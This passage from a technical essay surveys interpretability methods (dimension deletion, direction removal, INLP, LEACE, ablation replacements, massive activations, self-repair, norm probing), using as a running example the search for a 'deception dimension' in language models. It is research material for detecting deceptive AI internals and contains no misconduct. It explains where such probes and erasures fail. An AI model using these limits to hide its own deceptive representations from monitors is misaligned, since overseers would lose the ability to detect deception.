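where Δ is the difference between the two class averages, λᵢ is the variance of the noise along its i-th principal axis, and θᵢ is the angle between that axis and Δ. Noise that runs along Δ hurts the probe. When the noise is concentrated elsewhere, a probe can read the signal along the quiet axes and do better than it would with independent noise. The noise-cancelling pair x₁ and x₂ from earlier works this way. The shared noise runs along (1, 1), and the probe reads along (1, −1), where there is none. Deleting either dimension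 removes the quiet axis, so the score drops much further than the formula for independent noise predicts.

In real neural populations, the noise seems to make the signal more redundant. Moosavi and colleagues analysed recordings of about 18,000 to 21,000 neurons in the visual cortex of each of five mice looking at tilted gratings. In one mouse, their fit implies that d′² grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.52, rather than in proportion to it. At that rate, deleting half the neurons would reduce a d′ of 4 to about 3.3, compared with 2.8 for independent noise. They conclude that the information keeps growing without limit as neurons are added, whereas *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* had found signs that shared noise limits it.

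### Superposition

The calculations so far have involved one concept, but a hidden state carries many. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which they call superposition.

In one experiment, a small network was trained to compress five features of different importance into two dimensions and then recover them. The last step of the recovery was a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. When the features were often active together, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

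Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, reading along its neighbours' directions gives 0.31, and reading along the other two gives −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and subtracting a small constant before the ReLU removes the 0.31 as well. But when several features are active at once, the false readings can add up and pass the threshold, so superposition works only for features that are usually absent.

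Deleting one dimension of this arrangement affects all five features. Suppose their directions lie at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. Deleting the first coordinate leaves second coordinates of 0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59 and −0.95. The feature at 0 degrees disappears. The features at 72 and 144 degrees now differ only in size, so a weaker activation of the first looks the same as a stronger activation of the second. The features at 288 and 216 degrees become confused in the same way.

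In a large hidden state, the damage is milder but just as widespread. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.036, so a model can represent many more than 768 features with little interference between any two. Deleting one coordinate removes, on average, 1/768 of each feature's squared length.

Sparse autoencoders provide most of the evidence that large models use superposition. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) cite the millions of features that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Hidden states typically have only thousands of dimensions. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers choose the size of the autoencoder's dictionary in advance. An autoencoder can also split one concept into several features, which Garg, Yu and colleagues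 (2025) give as a reason to look for a different unit of analysis in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*.

Finding that single dimensions respond to several concepts is weak evidence of superposition. As *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* stresses, a model could have fewer concepts than dimensions, all on perpendicular directions, and still mix them in every coordinate because the directions are rotated relative to the axes. We would therefore expect deleting a dimension to disturb many concepts at once, with or without superposition.

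Even when a concept lines up with a single dimension, that dimension may also encode other concepts. Fraser and Wielopolski trained small autoencoders to reproduce colours from four numbers, and used labels on about 0.1% of the examples to pull red towards the first number. Permanently zeroing that dimension raised the mean squared error by 0.33 for red, about as bad as outputting a random colour, and by 0.34 for cyan, the opposite of red. When they added a fifth dimension and a training penalty that pushed other colours off red's dimension, zeroing it still ruined the reconstruction of red but left cyan intact. Ordinary language models are trained without such a penalty, so deleting a "deception dimension" could also damage something unrelated.

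### Removing a direction instead of a dimension

If concepts lie along directions, the natural edit is to remove a direction. For a direction w of length 1, this means replacing each hidden state h with

h′ = h − (h·w)w.

The number h·w measures how far h extends along w. The formula subtracts that component from h, so h′·w is 0 for every example. Rotating the vectors and w together rotates the result in the same way, so this edit, unlike dimension deletion, does not depend on the choice of axes.

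Suppose that the signal lies along w = (1, 1)/√2. For the deceptive answer (3, 1), h·w is 4/√2, so the formula subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1). The full comparison is:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1), (1, 3) | (−1, −3), (−3, −1) |
| First coordinate deleted | 1, 3 | −3, −1 |
| Second coordinate deleted | 3, 1 | −1, −3 |
| Direction w removed | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | (1, −1), (−1, 1) |

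Deleting either coordinate leaves the other, whose sign still separates the classes perfectly. Removing w makes the two classes identical, so no classifier can tell them apart. The vectors still differ along (1, −1), so another concept stored there would survive.

In this example w was known in advance, but real studies have to estimate it. The obvious estimate is the weight vector of a trained probe, but removing that direction does not always remove the concept. For the noise-cancelling pair, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, the best probe has weights (1, −1). Removing that direction replaces both coordinates with their average, (s + 2n)/2, which still contains the signal s. A retrained probe has an AUROC of 0.59, so the concept is still present but harder to read.

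### Iterative nullspace projection

One response is to remove directions repeatedly. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for this called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Elazar and colleagues later used for their tests on BERT. Each round trains a new linear classifier and removes the directions it uses by projecting the data onto its nullspace, the set of vectors that the classifier's weights map to zero. With two classes, each round removes one direction, and with more classes it can remove several. The rounds continue until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. The projections from all the rounds combine into a single matrix P, which can then be applied to new hidden states.

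Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from GloVe word vectors. They ran 35 rounds on the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased words, and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

That conclusion does not follow, because the number of rounds does not measure the size of the concept. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) repeated the gender experiments with a single projection, which removes the direction between the two class averages. Gender was then about as hard for linear classifiers to recover as after 35 rounds of INLP, and the rest of the space changed less. Similarly, INLP needed to remove 36 and 264 directions from BERT in the work by Elazar and colleagues, but a method that chooses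 its directions better may need far fewer.

### LEACE

Removing the difference between class averages works because *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same average vector. This holds for any convex loss, including the losses used to train most linear probes.

If every class has the same average vector, a constant guess does at least as well as a linear probe when the loss is convex. Because the probe is linear, its average output on a class is its output on the class's average vector, which is the same for every class. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss of that average output, so guessing that output every time does at least as well. Conversely, if the averages differ, giving the probe a small weight along the difference will reduce the loss.

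Many edits make the averages equal. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) finds the one that changes the vectors least on average:

1. Subtract the overall average μ from each vector and whiten the result, which means transforming the data so that it has the same variance in every direction and no correlations.
2. Find the part of each whitened vector that lies along the directions correlated with the label.
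3. Transform that part back to the original scale and subtract it from the original vector.

With two classes, the steps reduce to

h′ = h − [uᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / uᵀΣ⁻¹u] u,

where u is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. The fraction uses the whole vector, correlations included, to estimate how much of u to subtract.

The noise-cancelling pair shows why this matters. The class averages differ only in x₁, so u points along the first axis. The fraction works out so that LEACE subtracts x₁ − x₂, which is exactly s, from the first coordinate. For n = 4, the methods give:

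| Method | Deceptive (5, 4) becomes | Honest (3, 4) becomes | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 19 |
| Removing the difference of averages | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | 10 |
| LEACE | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 1 |

All three methods remove the concept. INLP also removes everything else in the vector, while LEACE changes only s and leaves the noise n in both coordinates.

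The difference is large in BERT too. LEACE needed 17 directions to remove 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions after 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. The choice of method also affected which layer seemed to matter most for part of speech. When the researchers edited one layer at a time and let the rest of BERT run, INLP harmed word prediction most at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. The LEACE result is more credible because INLP removed almost half the vector.

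A similar comparison in larger models shows that much of an apparent effect can be collateral damage. The same researchers removed part-of-speech information at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, working from first to last because each edit changes what later layers receive. This raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that also equalises the averages, but ignores correlations between dimensions, raised the error to 3.24. With only the older method, the researchers would have greatly overestimated how much LLaMA depends on part of speech.

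### What the linear guarantee covers

The claim that no linear probe can recover the concept applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. On new examples the averages will differ slightly by chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this error grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the size of the fitting sample. A deception study with a few hundred examples and several thousand dimensions could therefore leave a trace that a linear probe can detect.

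He and colleagues also point out that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when both classes have the same average. For example, if honest answers always score 0 and deceptive ones score 1, 1, 1 and −3, both classes average 0. The deceptive answer still scores higher in three out of four pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained to minimise the usual loss on these data would output a constant, with an AUROC of 0.5, so finding the signal would require another method.

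The concept can also remain perfectly readable within subgroups. Imagine that three of four deceptive answers are about medicine and the fourth is about sport, while the honest answers have the opposite mix. After erasure, one coordinate might look like this:

| Topic | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −1 (three answers) | −3 (one answer) |
| Sport | 3 (one answer) | 1 (three answers) |

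Deceptive and honest answers both average 0, as the guarantee requires, but anyone who knows the topic can still separate them without error. Researchers have proved that, when a concept and a task label are associated, no edit can remove the linear trace of the concept both overall and among examples with the same task label while keeping a linear signal for the task. They also found this problem in hospital X-rays, where classifiers could still detect a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis after LEACE had removed that concept.

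The most important limit of linear erasure is that it can leave nonlinear traces of a concept. Suppose that deceptive answers lie at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and honest ones at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Both classes average (0, 0), so no linear probe can do better than guessing and LEACE would change nothing, but the norm separates the classes perfectly. In the gender experiment, 35 rounds of INLP reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A transformer's MLPs are also nonlinear, so later layers could in principle use information that linear erasure leaves behind.

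*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove these traces by replacing INLP's linear classifiers with neural networks and using their gradients to decide how to move each vector. But *LEACE* notes that erasers designed for one family of nonlinear functions have failed to generalise to others. It conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the vector, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

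### Whether one direction is the right unit

Direction removal assumes that a concept has a single direction, and recent work suggests that this is often only roughly true. Some concepts need more than one direction. For example, when Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colours to two dimensions, the hues formed a wheel, and no single direction can represent position on a circle.

Garg and colleagues propose replacing directions with a learned list of representative vectors and assigning each token to the closest one. To test this, they removed the matching vector's direction from a sentence's representation and measured how a classifier's accuracy changed. On movie reviews, accuracy fell by 30% for the language model Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 0.7% when they removed the directions of the most active features of a sparse autoencoder trained across layers. On BERT, removing the autoencoder's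 directions lowered accuracy more, by 43.5% compared with 35.6%.

These drops are hard to interpret. With RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, removing the matching vector reduced accuracy to 6%. Guessing would give about 50% on a task with two answers, and reversing the classifier's answers would give 94%, so the hidden states still contained information about sentiment. A representative vector also resembles the hidden states assigned to it, so removing its direction may take away much of each hidden state, far more than removing the random direction that Garg and colleagues used for comparison.

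Even a concept with one direction in each context may not have the same direction in all of them. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure this with the cosine between a concept's directions in two contexts, such as the direction from circles to squares among red shapes and the one among blue shapes. In an image network they trained, the cosine levelled off well below 1, the value that earlier theories predicted training would reach. They also prove that two common nonlinear functions weaken the alignment, and report signs of this in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4.

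Imperfect alignment limits how well a probe transfers. If the class averages in the new context are 4 standard deviations apart, their formula gives an error rate of 2% for a perfectly aligned probe and 16% for one with a cosine of 0.5. Imperfect alignment limits removal even more, because subtracting one context's direction multiplies the length of the difference between class averages in the other by √(1 − cos²), which leaves 87% of it at a cosine of 0.5. Completely removing a deception direction estimated from simple factual statements could therefore leave most of the signal in place when the model misleads someone in a negotiation.

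## Zeroing dimensions while the model runs

Removing a direction from stored vectors shows what a probe can still read from them. To find out whether the model uses a dimension, a researcher has to overwrite it during the forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into an output, and run the later layers on the changed values. The researcher then measures the model's behaviour, such as how often it lies when told to, or how well it predicts the next word.

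The deletion tests shortened the vector, but a running model needs it at full length because later layers multiply it by matrices of fixed size. The dimension's value therefore has to be replaced with another, and the choice of replacement can change the result completely.

### What to put in the dimension's place

Researchers mostly use one of four replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the coordinate to 0.
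- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset.
- Resample ablation gives it the value it has on another, randomly chosen input.
- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024) proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, sets it to whichever constant harms the model least. They search for this constant by gradient descent.

All four remove the coordinate's information about the current input, but they differ in what else they change. Suppose a dimension is 9 for honest answers and 11 for deceptive ones, and that both are equally common. The average squared change in the number that later layers receive is:

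| Replacement | New value | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 101 |
| Mean | 10 | 1 |
| Resample | 9 or 11 | 2 |
| Optimal | 10 | 1 |

With zero ablation, 100 of the 101 in squared change comes from moving the dimension far from its usual value, which has nothing to do with deception. Resampling does slightly worse than using the mean because half the time it supplies the value for the wrong kind of answer. The optimal constant equals the mean here because the table measures squared change in the coordinate itself. In a real model, the damage depends on how later layers respond, so the optimal constant can be far from the mean.

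Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from a misleading new value "spoofing". They measured both on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time and measured how far the predictions moved from the original ones. For the median component, optimal ablation changed the predictions only 11% as much as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Every method deletes the same information, so most of the change under the three older methods must have come from spoofing.

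A fifth option, counterfactual ablation, takes the replacement value from a matched prompt. In this task, the matched prompt was the same sentence with different names. In a deception study, it could be the same factual statement under an instruction to be honest. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the older methods where good matches exist. Optimal ablation ranked the components similarly to counterfactual ablation (a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation).

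### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Zero ablation is most misleading for outlier dimensions, the few coordinates whose values are far larger than the rest. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva et al., 2021) found two in BERT, numbers 308 and 381. It identified them as dimensions whose gain and bias in a layer's last normalisation step were both at least three standard deviations from the average, in at least half the layers. Setting a dimension's gain and bias to zero in all 12 layers makes that coordinate zero in every layer's output. Doing this for both dimensions changes 48 weights.

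Zeroing two outlier dimensions in BERT raised its loss at predicting hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53. When two random dimensions were zeroed instead, the loss averaged 2.31 over 1,000 draws. In RoBERTa, zeroing a single outlier dimension raised the loss from 1.99 to 5.23.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, later found even more extreme values at particular tokens in larger models. They call a single coordinate of one token's hidden state a "massive activation" if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, these occur in two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averages 2,557, whereas the median magnitude is about 0.2. Sun and colleagues also found ten dimensions in the same model that are large at many tokens, and none of them held a massive activation.

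They overwrote the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the model continue:

| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting at most four numbers per input to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so much that the model became useless. Setting the same numbers to nonzero constants had almost no effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that these numbers, which they call massive activations, act as fixed biases. The largest has a standard deviation of 141 across inputs, so zero is about 18 standard deviations from its usual value. Sun and colleagues also found that later layers direct most of their attention to the tokens that hold these values, which adds a nearly constant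 term to the attention output.

Part of the damage may come from normalisation, which divides a hidden state by a number proportional to its length before the next layer uses it. For example, the vector (100, 3, 4) has a length of about 100, so dividing by the length turns the last two coordinates into 0.03 and 0.04. If the first coordinate is set to zero, the length is only 5 and they become 0.6 and 0.8, twenty times as large. Zeroing one huge number therefore changes every other number that the next layer receives.

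However, a dimension can be large and still have little effect on a model's predictions. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studied dimensions that dominate cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two hidden states are. In the last layer of XLNet, a model of about BERT's size, one dimension averaged 180 while the others averaged close to 0. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed each dimension in turn in the last four layers of four models and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. Zeroing the dominant dimensions in XLNet and GPT-2 barely changed them.

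This seems to conflict with Kovaleva and colleagues' finding that XLNet and GPT-2 were also vulnerable. The most likely explanation is that Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a dimension throughout the model, whereas a change near the end leaves few layers to disrupt. The two studies also used different criteria to select dimensions.

The maximum size of these values varies greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximums of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that values in Gemma 3 exceeded the largest number a common 16-bit format can represent, about 65,500. The same zeroing experiment could therefore severely damage one model and only mildly affect another for reasons unrelated to the concept under study.

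### How an outlier produces a false location

Suppose a researcher zeroes a massive activation and finds that the model no longer lies when told to. Lying on instruction requires the model to understand the prompt, recall the true answer and produce a different one, and a model with infinite perplexity can do none of this. The deception score collapses along with the model's other abilities, even though the dimension is nearly constant and so carries almost no information about whether an answer is deceptive.

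Comparing the result with zeroing random dimensions doesn't expose the error. Sun and colleagues zeroed an equal number of activations of about median size and saw no loss of performance, so the massive activations passed this test easily. But the comparison matched only the number of coordinates, not the size of the edit. Zeroing the largest coordinate moves the hidden state by about 2,557, compared with about 0.2 for a typical one. A size-matched control would add a random vector of length 2,557 at the same token and layer. If that harms deception as much, the damage from zeroing is weak evidence about the role of that particular dimension.

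The other obvious control is to measure unrelated tasks, but one such task may not be enough. Kovaleva and colleagues trained BERT on the tasks of GLUE, a standard set of language tests, and then zeroed its outlier dimensions. Four of the tasks show the problem (changes are in points on each task's own scale):

| Zeroed | Sentence similarity | Grammatical acceptability | Inference | Duplicate questions |
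|---|---|---|---|---|
| 308 | −23.4 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| 381 | −4.4 | −22.2 | −13.7 | −10.8 |
| Both | −44.1 | −32.3 | −27.9 | −13.0 |
| Random pair | 0.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

Dimension 381 matters for grammar, but the other columns show that it also matters for inference and for recognising duplicate questions. A researcher who tested only the first two tasks would miss this and find a double dissociation, with similarity in dimension 308 and grammar in dimension 381. A deception study would therefore need several unrelated tasks, including some that are about as difficult as lying and require the same kind of answer.

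When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed both dimensions before training BERT on the tasks, the losses shrank to between 0.7 and 2.9 points. BERT could learn every task nearly as well without these dimensions, so the information the tasks require can't have been only there.

Mean ablation is the simplest protection against this kind of error. It keeps a dimension's mean value and removes only the variation, which is the part that could distinguish honest from deceptive answers. In LLaMA2-7B, it would have shown that the massive activations were not a plausible site for any concept.

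Outlier dimensions can also distort estimated concept directions. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) estimated a direction for negation in each of four languages. In Gemma-3-4B and 12B, a few massive dimensions substantially inflated the similarity between the languages' directions, which could make a quirk of the model look like a shared concept. In the Qwen and Llama models, the largest dimension accounted for at most 3.8% of the direction's norm.

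When ablating a direction, researchers can split its contribution into two parts and remove each separately. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this for the 50 most influential features of sparse autoencoders in nine models. It removed each feature's whole contribution, then only the part along the hidden states' first principal component, which massive activations tend to dominate, and then only the rest. Removing only the rest produced 71% of the whole effect in Llama-3.1-8B and 107% in Gemma-2-9B (the two parts need not add up to 100%). These features therefore affected the model mostly through directions outside the first component. A deception direction would be suspect if nearly all its effect came from that component.

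### Why outliers sit on single coordinates

The rotation argument does not explain why large values would gather in particular coordinates, so outlier dimensions are evidence that hidden states have a privileged basis. In their rotation experiments, Elhage and colleagues counted the dimensions in which a value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model had 20 to 60 such dimensions out of 1,280.

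They also used a test that needs no threshold. If the axes were arbitrary, the coordinates of a hidden state should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate. For example, a vector with 99 coordinates of about ±1 and one of 10 has a kurtosis of about 25. The kurtosis of the model's hidden states was far above 3, and a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3. A value above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out.

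To find the cause of the outliers, Elhage and colleagues then replaced layer normalisation with a version that treats all axes alike, but the outliers remained. Next they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, so that the layers computed in different coordinates from the residual stream. The outliers disappeared from the residual stream but remained in the coordinates that the layers used. The model performed as well as the original, so a transformer doesn't need a privileged basis in its residual stream. The researchers still considered the Adam optimiser the most likely cause of the outliers.

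Later experiments support this. According to *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a model with 12 million parameters develops outlier dimensions when trained with Adam but has no privileged basis when trained with plain gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before computing its scaling factors, which effectively eliminated the outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that Park and colleagues used a different optimiser to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers.

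Other work suggests that the large values also have a function. Sun and colleagues found that models didn't develop massive activations if their attention modules had explicit bias terms. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models of 160 and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the same kind of first-token outlier appeared inside it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists further influences, including how often a token occurs in the training data and how strongly training penalises large weights.

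Both explanations could be true. A need for a constant bias could explain why a model produces large values, and the optimiser could explain why they end up in one or two coordinates rather than along an arbitrary direction. In either case, the privileged coordinates we know most about are privileged for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the text.

The dimension with the huge value may not be the only one whose removal does general damage. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single coordinate in the input to one MLP determines whether massive activations appear. Zeroing that coordinate could plausibly disrupt the whole model even if its own value is ordinary, so researchers who exclude the largest dimensions still need to test the model on unrelated tasks.

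### When later layers compensate

Outliers make an irrelevant dimension look important. Later parts of the model can also compensate for what an ablation removed, which makes a site that does store the concept look unimportant.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one layer's attention or MLP output at the last token by replacing it with the output from other prompts. They then recorded the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of the model's preferred answer.

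The study compared two measures. A component's direct effect is what it adds to the logit with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when the component is ablated and later layers can respond. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is surprising because an ablation can also disrupt later layers, so one would expect the total effect to be at least as large. For ablations at middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

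In some cases, the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more after the ablation than before. In others, it came from late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit but lowered it less after the ablation. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to the logit, and this causes an MLP to subtract 0.7. Removing the attention layer's output also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. It is then unclear whether the layer's importance is 1 or 0.3.

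Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single attention heads in several models, using ordinary text. They define it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model predicted the right token more strongly after losing the head.

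They attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final hidden state, so normalisation enlarges what remains, including the evidence for the correct token from other components. Some of the apparent repair is therefore a by-product of the ablation itself. How often this enlargement occurs also depends on what replaces the head's output. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, it occurred 100% of the time with zero ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 91% with resampling.

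*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation is a property the model already has before any damage. On this view, zero, mean and resample ablation are different doses of one intervention, and each reveals a different amount of the same compensation.

The main control is to report the direct effect beside the total effect. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests compensation, but there is no sign of it if both are small. Holding the normalisation factor at its original value removes the part of the compensation that comes from normalisation. Another control is to ablate the suspected backups together with the original site. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a main set of components, then tests which others have become important. It finds that some components that seemed unimportant in the intact model matter once the main set is gone.

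These studies ablated layers and attention heads, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the same happens for individual features. It could easily happen for a dimension of the residual stream. If a researcher zeroes dimension 300 at layer 10, layer 11 can write the same information back into it, or into other dimensions. Zeroing the dimension at every later layer, as Kovaleva and colleagues did, keeps the information out of dimension 300 but not out of the others. A null result from zeroing one dimension at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the dimension plays no part in deception.

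### Hidden states the model never produces

An ablation can also change behaviour by creating a hidden state unlike any that the model produces on real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is hard to avoid when editing coordinates. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that some combination will fall outside for nearly any shape, the exception being a box aligned with the axes. Resample ablation has this problem even though each number it uses is realistic.

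Grant and colleagues also built a tiny network in which such a state activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that stays silent on natural inputs. Its hidden states have four coordinates, and it assigns an input to class A if a score is above zero. The score is the sum of three units, each followed by a ReLU. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, which is never positive for a natural state. The same network shows how zeroing can create an apparent location:

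| Class | Natural state | Score | Score with h₃ zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The coordinate h₃ equals 1 in every natural state, so it carries no information about the class. Yet zeroing h₃ changes the score for class A but not for class B, because doing so activates the third unit only for class A. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that h₃ helps represent class A. Testing unrelated inputs would not necessarily reveal the mistake, because the effect is specific to one class. Mean ablation would reveal it, because it sets h₃ to 1 and therefore changes nothing.

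In their demonstration, Grant and colleagues added the difference between the class averages to two class-B states, and the network then classified both as A. For one of them, this happened only because the third unit became active. When they moved that edited state back to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states, the unit became inactive again and the network no longer classified the state as A.

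Interventions used in practice also push activations outside their natural range. The researchers found measurable divergence with three common methods: adding a difference of averages, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping learned subspaces between inputs. Divergence can be harmless. For example, a change that lies entirely along directions that the next layer's weights map to zero leaves that layer's output the same. The harm depends on whether the edit activates something that natural inputs would not.

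The first control is to compare the distance between edited and natural states with the distance among natural states. The second is to bring an edited state back into the natural range, as in the tiny network, and see whether the effect survives. Grant and colleagues also penalised distance from natural states while training the subspace method on a Llama-based model. A small penalty reduced the divergence without making the intervention less effective. They caution that less divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

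An edit can also look harmless in one context and change behaviour in another. In an extended version of Grant and colleagues' network, an edited state produced class A when a separate context value was below 0.75 and class C when it was above. Without the edit, the value would have needed to reach 1 to produce class C. They therefore recommend repeating interventions across many contexts. For deception, that would mean varying the topic and the wording of the instruction as well as the statement the model has to judge.

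## Randomising the norm of stored hidden states

Deleting or zeroing a dimension usually changes a vector's length too, so neither experiment can show whether length itself carries information. It could, for example, if the hidden states for honest and deceptive answers pointed in the same direction but were typically longer for honest answers.

Klubička and Kelleher developed "probing with noise" to test this. The method scrambles the norm and the orientation separately and measures what information a probe can still extract. They have used it on grammar, word order, word meanings and, with a colleague, idioms. A researcher could apply the same steps to hidden states from honest and deceptive answers, but would run into the same problems.

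### How probing with noise works

Like dimension deletion, the method works on saved vectors:

1. Train a probe on the original vectors and score it on held-out examples.
2. Randomise the norm. For each vector, draw a new length at random between the smallest and largest norms in the data, and rescale the vector to that length.
3. Randomise the dimensions. Replace each vector with random numbers, then rescale them so that the new vector has the old one's norm.
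4. Randomise both, which leaves only noise.
5. Train and score a new probe on each altered version.

As in the deletion studies, Klubička and Kelleher averaged the AUROC over 50 runs and compared it with two baselines, random guesses and a probe trained on random vectors. They calculated a 99% confidence interval for each average and treated two averages as different only if their intervals didn't overlap.

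They conclude that the norm carries information about a property if the probe's score stays above chance after dimension randomisation and falls to chance when the norm is randomised too. The second condition guards against a probe that scores above chance because of a pattern in the noise itself.

A drop in probe score after norm randomisation is not by itself evidence that the norm encodes a concept, because random rescaling does some harm of its own. With GloVe, scores fell slightly on nearly every task, including tasks where the norm alone was useless. Suppose one coordinate is 3 for deceptive answers and 2 for honest ones. Multiplying a deceptive answer's vector by 0.6 and an honest one's by 1.4 changes these values to 1.8 and 2.8, which reverses their order. Rescaling preserves the ratios between coordinates, but a probe needs more data to learn to use them.

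### Results for BERT and GloVe

Klubička and Kelleher tested ten properties of English sentences. As in the idiom study, they represented each sentence by the average of its BERT or GloVe word vectors. In the bigram shift task, the probe has to detect whether two neighbouring words have swapped places. In semantic odd-man-out, it has to detect whether a different noun or verb has replaced the original. These are some of the results:

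| | Original | Norm randomised | Dimensions randomised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, bigram shift | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.556 | 0.497 |
| BERT, odd-man-out | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.527 | 0.500 |
| BERT, subject singular or plural | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.499 | 0.501 |
| GloVe, sentence length | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.548 | 0.500 |
| GloVe, subject singular or plural | 0.811 | 0.806 | 0.500 | 0.499 |

BERT's norm carries some information about bigram shift and odd-man-out, because a probe with nothing but the norm to go on scores above chance. For whether the subject is singular or plural, neither model's norm helps. (This concerns only what a probe can read. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, found that changing norms inside running models did impair subject–verb agreement.)

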